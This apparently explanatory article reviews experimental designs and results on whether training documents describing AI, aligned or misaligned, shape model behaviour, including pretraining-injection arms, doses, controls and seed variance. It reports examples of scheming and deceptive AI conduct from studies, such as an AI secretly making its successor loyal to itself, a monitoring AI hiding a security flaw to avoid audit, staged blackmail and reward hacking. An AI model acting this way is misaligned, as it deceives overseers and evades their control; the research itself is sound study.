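# Bridging Small Fine-Tuning Studies and Frontier Pretraining: Experimental Designs for Testing How Descriptions of AI Shape Models

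## What separates a small fine-tuning study from a frontier pretraining run

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its corpus. Some of those documents are about AI, including news reports, research papers, product pages, and science fiction. A model trained on them may learn not only facts about AI but also to behave the way they describe AI behaving. Researchers have produced versions of this effect by training finished models a little further on small sets of documents written for the purpose. Whether it also arises when such documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is a separate question that is far more expensive to test.

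### Training stages and description-following

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, usually on better data and with a falling learning rate, so that each batch of text changes the model's weights less and less. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed role. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own outputs over others.

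Few groups can afford to pretrain a large model. Most take a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and give it continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on added documents. These are often synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble ordinary corpus text while including content the researchers have chosen.

Description-following means behaving like the AI system described in training documents, without training on demonstrations of that behaviour. For example, a model is following a description if it answers in German after training only on the statement that the assistant answers in German. If it had trained on transcripts of the assistant answering in German, it would be imitating. Description-following is a case of out-of-context reasoning, the use of information from training that the prompt does not contain.

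Self-fulfilling misalignment is the worrying hypothesis that training models on text that depicts AI as misaligned (acting against its developers' intentions) makes them less aligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, but this line of experiments began with fine-tuning.

### The invented chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used a toy experiment to study whether a model that had read about a safety test could use that knowledge to pass it. They invented seven chatbots, each with a name and a task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of the tasks. Each test prompt gave a chatbot's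 name and a question, with 100 questions per chatbot. The model scored a point if it answered as that chatbot would.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 300 copies of each one-sentence description for up to five passes. Accuracy reached at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, and they attributed the gap to noise in the automatic grading of one task. When they instead trained the model on 300 ChatGPT paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots' tasks raised it further, but demonstrations without paraphrases had no effect.

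With both in place, accuracy rose with model size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10% for the smallest to 14%, 29% and then 37% for the largest. That trend is the main reason to expect frontier models to follow descriptions more. The 37% is an average over uneven tasks: the largest model scored 100% at repeating a stock phrase, 70% on antonyms, 60% on calling codes, and zero on both answering in German and answering incorrectly. Its average also ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the wording of the test prompt. Larger models were better at the same tasks even when the prompt contained the instruction, so part of the trend reflects task ability. The smallest models lagged mainly in doing what each chatbot does, since even they learned to state it.

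In one variant, Berglund and colleagues removed the chatbot's name from the prompt and referred to it indirectly, for instance as the assistant made by a fictitious company, so the model had to combine information from two documents. The best model scored 9%. A frontier assistant trained on the statement "AI systems resist being shut down" needs a similar extra step, since it must treat the statement as applying to itself.

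Later work has extended the result. Meinke and Evans, in *Tell, don't show* (2023), found that declarative statements shift how a model generalises even when they conflict with the examples in its training data. This effect grew with model size, though much less than scores on most benchmarks do. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI users change how much models trust and cooperate, even when the descriptions don't mention how the AI behaves. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic routinely uses the method, training its Claude models on synthetic documents about their intended character and on stories of well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in a staged scenario from 65% to 19%.

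### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Many of these studies share a recipe that *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The recipe starts with a "universe context", a long description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model extracts key facts from this description, lists the kinds of document that might mention each fact, drafts ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. Researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were pretraining text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues used 40,000 documents as their standard amount, and the model usually saw each one once. Their main target was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had already been through post-training.

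Wang and colleagues counted a model as believing a claim if its behavior was consistent with the claim across many contexts. By that measure, the recipe worked for all but the most implausible claims. A model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but picked out the true law when it had to reason about both versions side by side. Scores on this side-by-side test, the strictest of the four, fell steadily as the claims grew less plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Believe It or Not* that synthetic documents often, but not always, implant something that deserves to be called belief.

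Wang and colleagues compared training on real news articles about events after the model's knowledge cutoff with training on synthetic documents, matched by token count. Models learned the new facts about equally well from both. This supports using synthetic text as a substitute for natural text, at least for plain facts in a fine-tuning run. The support is weaker for behavioural tendencies, because a model can learn what people say about AI systems without acting it out, as the smaller GPT-3 models did with the chatbots.

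### How a frontier corpus differs

**Share of tokens.** In the original chatbot experiment, the added documents were the entire training set. More recently, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) mixed about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) with an equal amount of replay data, which is ordinary pretraining text that limits forgetting. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.002%. Dilution on that scale should weaken the effect. Berglund and colleagues diluted their descriptions with web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the mix. But the remaining 20% is still ten thousand times the share in the 10-trillion-token example.

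Share of the corpus may also be the wrong measure. Wang and colleagues found that belief rose with the number of documents, and a frontier corpus can hold a great many. Natural text about AI is not rare either. Tice and colleagues built a keyword blocklist to remove it, and the list flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, although it probably caught many passing mentions. An experimenter who plants a few thousand documents is therefore studying a much smaller exposure than the one at issue in self-fulfilling misalignment.

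Fine-tuning puts the documents at or near the end of training, and the test follows immediately. In pretraining, a document from the first half of the run is followed by trillions of tokens of other text, and later updates can overwrite what it taught. This should also weaken the effect of any single document. On the other hand, early text may shape the concepts that later learning builds on. Berglund and colleagues raised both possibilities for pretraining in general. A large and varied corpus could make a given fact harder to retrieve, or it could embed the fact in a richer model of the world. Their experiments could not separate the two.

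**Learning rate.** Small studies mostly use low learning rates. The GPT-3 runs used 40% of the pretraining rate, and a rate of 0.00001 recurs in all three groups' open-model experiments. The higher rate in pretraining increases each document's immediate effect on the model, but it does the same for every later document, so whether it strengthens or weakens a document's lasting effect depends on where in the schedule the document falls. The effect of a second difference is clearer. Pretraining updates all the weights, while many small studies use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights implanted claims more strongly than LoRA did.

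**Number of paraphrases.** A natural corpus has an advantage over naive repetition because people state the same idea about AI in thousands of ways. In the chatbot experiment, replacing a tenth of the repeated copies with paraphrases was enough to raise accuracy above that of the untrained model. Nobody has settled why. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" does not become more likely to complete "B is" with "A", which suggests that rewording helps partly by changing the order of the parts. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* guessed that a few of the paraphrases produce most of the gain, and called for experiments to test this. If that is right, a model might still learn a behaviour that the corpus mentions only a handful of times. Synthetic document sets are already varied, so the frontier corpus has little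 advantage over them in paraphrasing.

**Competing text about AI.** The documents in a synthetic set agree with each other. Wang and colleagues came to regard this consistency as crucial. A million tokens of reworded universe context did about as well on their strictest test as a million tokens of finished documents in many genres. They had first credited much of their success to the revision step, but in June 2025 they found that a bug had left the unrevised drafts inconsistent. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. A web corpus, by contrast, describes AI systems as loyal, treacherous, useless and godlike, often on the same page, which should weaken the influence of any one description.

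Conflicting descriptions need not cancel out, though. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting chatbot descriptions to two invented news sources and made the training examples agree with one source more often than the other. When the more reliable source was right 90% of the time, the model always gave that source's answer about new chatbots; when it was right 75% of the time, the model did so in 92% of cases. The model only had to state the description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were inconclusive. Still, the result suggests that models weigh sources by how well they predict other text. If so, the apparent source of planted documents should matter as well as their number.

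**Model size.** The evidence is mixed because the studies measured different things. Larger models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA families were better at acting on descriptions of chatbots. Belief in wildly false claims stayed roughly flat from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A larger model is probably better at connecting a description to its own situation, which should make it follow descriptions more. It may also be better at recognising that a document is fictional, false or about another system. The GPT-3 and LLaMA results don't test this second ability, since nothing in the training set gave the models a reason to doubt the descriptions.

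Wang and colleagues mostly tested their models right after training them on the documents, but a frontier base model still has to go through all of post-training. That should weaken what the corpus taught about how AI assistants behave, since much of post-training targets the same behavior. Tice and colleagues found that post-training dampened their effects but didn't remove them. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on its pretraining expectations about AI in situations that safety training didn't cover, which would make the remaining effect patchy and easy to miss.

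Post-training can also amplify a description. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot documents and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 for answering in German. The model trained on documents about Pangolin quickly found the German bonus and averaged a reward of 9.16, while a control without those documents never found it and stayed below 1. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), documents tie two behaviours to the same character, and the second stays largely hidden until later fine-tuning on the first brings it out. In *Shallow Beliefs*, by contrast, documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as compatible with good behaviour did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training that involved such hacking.

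### Designs that vary the differences

Moving from fine-tuning to pretraining changes nearly all of these conditions at once, and some of the changes have opposite effects, so a single discount factor cannot correct a small study's results. Each of the following designs changes some conditions and holds others constant.

- Document injection into a from-scratch run gives the documents a realistic share, position and set of competitors, usually in a small model.
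- Late insertion, in midtraining or continued pretraining, changes position and learning rate, and serves as a cheaper proxy for a full run.
- Canary documents carry invented content found nowhere else, which removes competing text on that one point even in a very large corpus.
- A scaling sweep repeats one experiment at several model sizes, token budgets or doses in order to fit a trend.
- Post-training every arm, meaning every training condition, measures persistence: whether an effect in the base model remains in the assistant.

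## Fixing the claim, the dose, the outcome and the number of runs

Each of these designs compares a model that trained on the documents with one that did not. Write Y for a behavioural score, such as the percentage of test questions on which a model picks the misaligned answer. Y depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens T, the dose d, the insertion time s (the point in training at which the documents appear) and the post-training P. The claim under test is a difference between two values of Y:

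effect = Y(N, T, d, s, P) − Y(N, T, 0, s, P)

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes. A single model gives only one of them, since it either trained on the documents or didn't. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used the same framework to measure memorisation without training a second model. It measured how much better a model predicted passages after training on them, then subtracted the change for passages the model never trained on. This works because each passage has its own score. A behavioural tendency belongs to the whole model, so there is no untreated part to compare against, and the experimenter needs a second run.

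The two runs also differ by chance, because a random seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Lesci and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect on one model from the effect averaged over seeds and data orders. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates the average by training many models on random subsets of a corpus and comparing the models trained on a given document with those that weren't. A forecast about a future frontier model needs both the average and the spread around it, because the developer will train that model only once.

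### Five claims that need different evidence

The easiest claim to support is that an effect exists, meaning the difference is not zero for at least one setting of N, T, d, s and P. A test of this claim can use an unrealistically high dose.

A claim about an effect's direction requires the sign to stay the same when the experiment is repeated, and a claim about its size requires much more evidence. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), three fine-tuning runs with different seeds raised the rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, so no single run gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Even the agreement in direction is weak evidence, since three runs with no true effect would share a sign a quarter of the time.

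Persistence is a claim about P, so it needs identical post-training on both arms. A large effect in base models is no substitute.

The last kind of claim ranks two interventions, for instance documents spread through pretraining against the same documents added at the end. The experimenter compares Y under one intervention with Y under the other, without a control. Any error that shifts both arms equally cancels, so the ranking may carry over to a larger model even when the effect sizes don't. The ranking may also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments, written in the voice of an assistant with the desired values, into pretraining documents. Models that saw the comments from the start chose better in moral dilemmas than models that saw them only in the final stage, but the late models resisted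 jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) at least as well.

### Three measures of dose

An experimenter can state a dose as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a share of all training tokens. In a single experiment the three are interchangeable. They come apart when the corpus grows. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens to a 500-billion-token pretraining corpus. Their documents averaged roughly 740 tokens, which makes about 7 million documents. Suppose someone wants to repeat the experiment on a corpus twenty times as large:

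| | Corpus (tokens) | Documents added | Tokens added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 500 billion | 7 million | 5 billion | 1% |
| Same number of documents | 10 trillion | 7 million | 5 billion | 0.05% |
| Same share | 10 trillion | 140 million | 100 billion | 1% |

Either of the larger runs could reasonably be called "the same dose", although they differ by a factor of twenty. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of data is enough to influence a model as training grows. Until that is answered, researchers should report all three numbers with each result.

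Measuring the dose in documents can also give a different result from measuring it in tokens when document lengths differ. Minder and colleagues added comments averaging 53 tokens to 51.4 million documents. This affected about 10% of the documents in their corpus but added only 0.55% of its tokens, or 2.7 billion. Their dose was about seven times that of Tice and colleagues by document count, but about half by token count.

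A dose of zero also needs a definition. In most experiments it means that the researchers added no documents, but the training data still includes ordinary web text about AI. These experiments therefore measure the effect of adding more text to what is already there. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on text filtered with their blocklist chose the misaligned answer on 31% of questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model, so their unfiltered "zero" was quite different from no exposure.

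It also matters whether the documents are added to the corpus or take the place of other text. Tice and colleagues added them, so the treated models trained for about 1% longer than the control. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, substituted their experimental text for ordinary text, 3.7 billion tokens or 1.8% of a 210-billion-token run, which kept T the same in both arms. (They fitted ten experiments into that one run, which is valid only if the experiments don't influence each other.)

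### Choosing the outcome

Forced-choice questions require the fewest resources of any outcome measure and are the only practical one for many small models. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action, and made the misaligned action useful for a wide range of goals. They asked every question in eight formats covering both answer orders, because models can favour an answer for its position. They also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that the models would know the format.

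A model that doesn't understand a two-option question will score about 50%. When planted documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, they also moved it closer to that level, so a slight loss of ability could explain the rise. Guessing can't explain the drop to 9% with documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues also note that a model's choice of action on such questions measures its propensity, not its ability or readiness to carry the action out.

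Testing models in free chat can miss the behaviour entirely, even though it looks closer to real use. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. On test cases where the motives conflict, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

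The researchers then changed 2% of the examples (164) so that they favoured profit over the charter. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In chat, however, it behaved much as before, reciting the clauses and claiming to prefer rules to profit. In related runs with reinforcement learning, charter models sometimes quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then picked the cheap crew anyway. A study that measured only chat would have found the effect intact. Chat results alone would also have been misleading in *Shallow Beliefs*, where models spoke of reward hacking as the documents intended.

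Agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, come closest to what people worry about. But they are too hard for small models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in Tice's experiments, so the choice of N limits the choice of Y. Baines and colleagues cite work on larger models by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that midtraining documents led to no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agentic tests.

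A test's closeness to the documents matters as much as its format. Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents from questions based on articles and held out a second set of questions based on textbooks. Documents about aligned AI lowered misalignment from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Documents about misaligned AI raised misalignment on the article questions, but it stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. The textbook questions are still fairly close to the documents, since the same model wrote both sets in the same format. An experiment should include at least one near test like this and one that differs from the documents in topic and format, because effects tend to fade with distance.

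Weak models often need a different scoring method. Minder and colleagues found that their models hedged or refused when asked to answer a dilemma freely, so they measured the probability that the model assigned to each option instead. Such scores are also less noisy. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a set of 7-billion-parameter models was still at chance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, when asked to pick a letter. When scored by the probabilities they assigned to the answer texts, the same models got 37%, and the spread between seeds fell by more than half.

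A probability can shift without changing any answer, though, so this method is better suited to claims about whether an effect exists and which direction it takes than to claims about how often a model will misbehave. Scoring can also fail in only one arm of an experiment. After further training on chemistry text, Minder's models lost the ability to reply with a single letter, and the researchers had to supply the opening words of the answer before scoring it.

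### Controls

Three comparison arms cover most alternative explanations:

- no added text, which gives the baseline Y(N, T, 0, s, P);
- unrelated text of equal length, which accounts for the extra training and for whatever the documents displaced;
- text on the same topic with opposite content, which separates the message from the subject.

Baines and colleagues used the second and third. Their control models trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated web-style documents, and the charter and profit documents served as opposites of each other. The unrelated text mattered in a test of how far the charter's rules generalise, because without that control, all of the charter models' good behaviour would have looked like an effect of the documents. The later fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Both the charter models and the control models learned those five fully,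 so the fine-tuning alone was enough to teach them. On the two clauses that appeared only in the documents, one charter model scored 53% against 19% for its control, and a smaller one scored 37% against 26%.

Ordinary web text doesn't control for the writing style of the model that generated the synthetic documents. Documents from the same model on a neutral subject would be a stricter control.

The control that small studies most often lack is a model trained on documents with the opposite message, and including it can change how a result is interpreted. If both kinds of document move the score in the same direction, the topic itself accounts for at least part of the effect. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI scored far below the unfiltered baseline on misalignment, but the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also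 scored below it. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Whatever the reason, the gap between the two treated models estimates the message's effect more cleanly than the gap between either one and the baseline.

Two more controls concern the form of the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content, which tests whether the document format adds anything. A strict test of description-following also requires documents without worked examples. Baines and colleagues found many worked examples in their charter documents. When they replaced the examples of the two untaught clauses with the same number of tokens of pure description, the gain on those clauses shrank in both models.

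### Noise between runs

The error bars in Tice's results come from the eight prompt formats, so they measure how much one model's score depends on the wording of the question. They don't measure how far the score would move if the same arm were retrained from another seed. Adding more prompts would shrink the error bars without reducing this variation between seeds. Tice and colleagues trained each arm once and acknowledge that the cost ruled out more seeds.

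The standard error of a difference between arms follows in three steps. Let sd be the standard deviation of Y across runs that differ only in their seed, and assume it is the same in both arms. The mean of n runs has variance sd²/n. The runs are independent, so the variance of the difference between two such means is the sum of their variances, 2sd²/n. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = sd × √(2/n)

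If the sd across runs is 3 points, the difference between two arms with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval of about ±8 points (1.96 × 4.2). The 6-point rise from documents about misaligned AI then has an interval from about −2 to 14, which includes zero. The 36-point fall from documents about aligned AI has an interval from about 28 to 44. The 6-point effect is distinguishable from zero only if the sd is below about 2.2 points, while the 36-point effect is distinguishable at any sd up to about 13. With one run per arm, this experiment therefore gives good support for self-fulfilling alignment, but not for self-fulfilling misalignment from planted documents.

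More runs narrow the interval, but slowly, and the experimenter usually has to estimate the sd from the same few runs. That calls for a wider multiplier from the t distribution:

| Runs per arm | Standard error | 95% margin, sd known to be 3 | 95% margin, sd estimated as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | ±8.3 | cannot be computed |
| 2 | 3.0 | ±5.9 | ±12.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | ±4.8 | ±6.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | ±3.4 | ±3.9 |
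| 10 | 1.3 | ±2.6 | ±2.8 |

A margin just under 6 points is still not enough to plan on, because a true 6-point effect would fall below it about half the time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) gives the standard formula for the number of runs per arm, n, needed to detect an effect Δ with 90% power at the 5% level: n ≥ 2 × (3.24 × sd/Δ)². An sd of 3 and an effect of 6 require six runs per arm. Tice and colleagues report 20,000 GPU-hours per run, so two arms would take 240,000 GPU-hours.

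Everything here depends on the sd, and published values vary widely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and spent some weeks interpreting differences between their training recipes. Then they ran one recipe three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an sd of 4.4 points. The range was larger than any recipe effect they had measured. The lowest-scoring run failed to put its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of the noise came from formatting.

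Pretraining results seem to vary less between runs, at least for ability. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.2 points on a benchmark of 10,000 questions to 2.2 points on one of 100. All ten models saw the data in the same order, so these figures exclude any variation caused by data order.

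van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied both the initial weights and the data, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely stable, and Tice and colleagues cite this suite as reassurance about their single runs. Other results from it are less reassuring:

- Models with similar accuracy often got different questions right. Their agreement on individual answers was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
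- Two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong, with sudden spikes in training loss and lower final scores. If one run in five did so, an experiment with one run in each of two arms would include a bad one 36% of the time.
- Scores for gender bias varied a great deal between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues put this down to unreliable tests and not to real differences in bias.

Gender bias is the closest thing in the suite to a behavioural tendency. An unreliable test also widens the interval as much as an unstable model does. A standard deviation of 3 points is therefore a plausible working figure for a misalignment score, but it remains an assumption until someone repeats such a run.

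Two designs can require fewer runs than repeating every arm. One is to repeat only the control, which gives an estimate of the sd and a shared comparison for every treated arm. With three control runs and one treated run, the standard error is sd × √(1 + 1/3), or 3.5 points in the example. The other is to give both arms the same initial weights and document order, as Minder and colleagues did for the ordinary documents in some of their arms. If the noise in paired runs has correlation ρ, the standard error falls to sd × √(2(1 − ρ)/n). Training can amplify small differences, so ρ may be low, and an experimenter has to measure it before relying on this reduction.

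Claims about trends need even more runs. In the moral dilemmas, Minder's early comments beat late ones by about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 19 in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as many tokens. The 15-point increase is a difference between two differences, so it combines the noise from four runs. With one run per condition and a standard deviation of 3 points, its 95% margin of error is about 12 points.

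## Injecting documents into a model trained from scratch

The most direct way to test whether descriptions of AI shape a pretrained model is to pretrain several models on data that differ only in those descriptions. Tice and colleagues did this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models in what they call the first controlled study of self-fulfilling misalignment. Their design is worth following closely because later experiments can avoid most of its weaknesses at little extra cost.

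### The four arms

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public collection of web text, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining mix had 25 billion tokens of long documents from DCLM, 24 billion of higher-quality text and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. The arms differed as follows:

- The unfiltered arm used this data as it was.
- The filtered arm used the same data with most text about AI removed.
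- The misalignment-upsampled arm used the unfiltered data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- The alignment-upsampled arm used the unfiltered data plus the same amount of text in which an AI chooses the aligned action.

In both upsampled arms, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of pretraining and about 1% of midtraining.

The filter was a keyword blocklist with two rules. It flagged any document that contained a term from a list of AI laboratories, AI safety organisations, technical terms and fictional villains such as HAL 9000. It also flagged any document that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents, aiming to catch all 230 that showed non-human intelligences in conflict with people while flagging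 less than 10% of the corpus. After removing the flagged documents, they resampled from the rest to keep the total at 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique.

The test questions were written before the synthetic documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 "Article" questions from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk, and 1,503 "Textbook" questions from an introductory textbook on AI safety. In one Article question, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to comply.

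Other language models then wrote documents for each Article question, about 2,800 in which the AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The models received the scenario, the action taken and the action rejected, with instructions to explain the choice in terms of the AI's preferences without quoting the two options. They wrote the documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. They wrote none for the Textbook questions.

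### Results before and after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which closely followed the public recipe for Olmo 3, an open model. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained scores come from tests without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question).

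| Arm | Article, base | Textbook, base | Article, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Alignment upsampled | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Post-training shrank the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on the Article questions from 14 points to 4. The remaining gap was about 10 points when the system prompt told the models that they were AI assistants, so how much of the filter's effect persists depends on the prompt.

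The alignment-upsampled model got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking.

The misalignment-upsampled model went from the worst score to one below the baseline, and it stayed below the baseline with every system prompt tested and on both sets of questions. The difference between the two upsampled models is a cleaner measure of the message's effect. It fell from 42 points to 14 on the Article questions and from 34 to 9 on the Textbook questions, so roughly a quarter to a third of the effect persisted.

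### The overlap between documents and questions

A model may score well on the Article questions largely because it has absorbed what the AI did in thousands of accounts of the same scenario. The Textbook questions test for this. The effect of the alignment documents carries over to them, so it is not just recall of particular scenarios. The small effect of the misalignment documents does not carry over.

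However, the held-out questions in the Textbook set cover the same topics as the other set, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight, and are written in the same style. In many of the paper's examples, the aligned option includes a downside ("even though this might...") and the misaligned option includes an excuse ("since..."). A model that had learned only that the AI in such texts accepts the downside would do well on both sets.

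A side experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some evidence on how far the effect spreads. They took filtered models and replaced the scenario documents in midtraining with fiction about well-behaved AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories reduced misalignment much less. When the researchers discussed an early version of the work on a forum, one commenter took this to suggest that much of the main effect came from the scenario documents being similar to the test questions. The reply was that the stories were far less dense than the scenario documents, with perhaps a twentieth as many direct statements about how the AI should behave. Both explanations fit the data. Training on equally dense documents about unrelated AI behaviour would distinguish between them, but nobody has reported that experiment.

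Results from personality questionnaires were also mixed. The alignment documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, although no document was written to target those traits, but made little difference to its scores for the five standard traits, such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the personality differences.

The two kinds of document also differ in more than the AI behaviour they describe. The printed misalignment examples include a paper about a monitoring AI that hides a security flaw to avoid an audit, which the paper treats as a failure and discusses how to prevent. A model trained on such a text gets evidence that AIs behave this way, but also that the behaviour is wrong. This could help explain why the misalignment documents had a small effect on the base model and why post-training reversed it so easily. An experimenter could test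 this by adding an arm whose documents report the same acts without condemning them.

### Differences between the runs other than the documents

For the unfiltered baseline, Tice and colleagues took a pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project and ran the new midtraining on it. They trained the upsampled models from scratch, with the data in a different order and about 1% more of it. Any comparison with the baseline therefore includes the effects of the new order and the extra tokens.

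The extra tokens probably matter little, but the new data order may matter more. After post-training, the alignment-upsampled model scored 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the baseline. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored 55% compared with 66%. The researchers mention the new data order as a possible cause of such changes. A fifth model, trained on the same alignment documents mixed into the filtered corpus, supports this explanation. It scored 84% on ARC-Easy and 66% on PIQA, though it lost 11 points on a mathematics test where the alignment-upsampled model lost 5. If the documents had caused the drops on ARC-Easy and PIQA, both models should have shown them. Individual scores in this suite seem to move by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to the documents. The misalignment scores may be steadier because they average over thousands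 of questions and eight formats, but a 6-point difference from an inherited baseline is still weak evidence.

The difference between the two upsampled models is more reliable, because both were trained from scratch on reshuffled data with the same number of added tokens about the same scenarios. They differ by 42 points on one set of questions and 34 on the other.

Another limitation is that each arm was trained only once. This matters less for the alignment documents, because other models in the suite serve as partial replications. Five more base models were trained with alignment documents, either at a different point in training or in a filtered corpus, and all five scored 6% or lower on the Article questions. Counting the original arm, chance is very unlikely to have produced six low scores.

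Related runs with the misalignment documents gave conflicting results. The main model's misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain the drop. In an early version, Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining, and that model's misalignment rate after post-training was 60%, compared with 46% for the baseline. The later arms with late insertion also ended above the baseline. The finding that exposure to misalignment can leave an assistant better behaved therefore rests on a single run with an unusual drop in misalignment. Repeating that arm with a second seed would be more useful than adding almost any new condition.

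The early version shows the risk of reading patterns into single runs. It reported that harmless fine-tuning on coding and multiple-choice questions returned the unfiltered and misalignment-upsampled models to their base misalignment rates. When Tice and colleagues repeated the test with much more data, the pattern disappeared, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

Every arm had the same multiple-choice practice in both midtraining and fine-tuning, so the practice cannot by itself create a difference between arms. It does affect what the scores mean, because it trains a model to pick the option an examiner would mark as correct, which on these questions is nearly always the aligned one. A model might therefore score well because it knows the expected answer. A capable model can identify that answer easily. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model from OpenAI, chose the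 misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

The researchers' second validation is more reassuring. They fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which tends to make models misbehave well beyond the subject of the advice. Misalignment scores rose substantially in every arm, so the questions can detect a change in behaviour that has nothing to do with learning about AI. The alignment documents gave no consistent protection against this kind of damage.

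### Whether the timing of the documents matters

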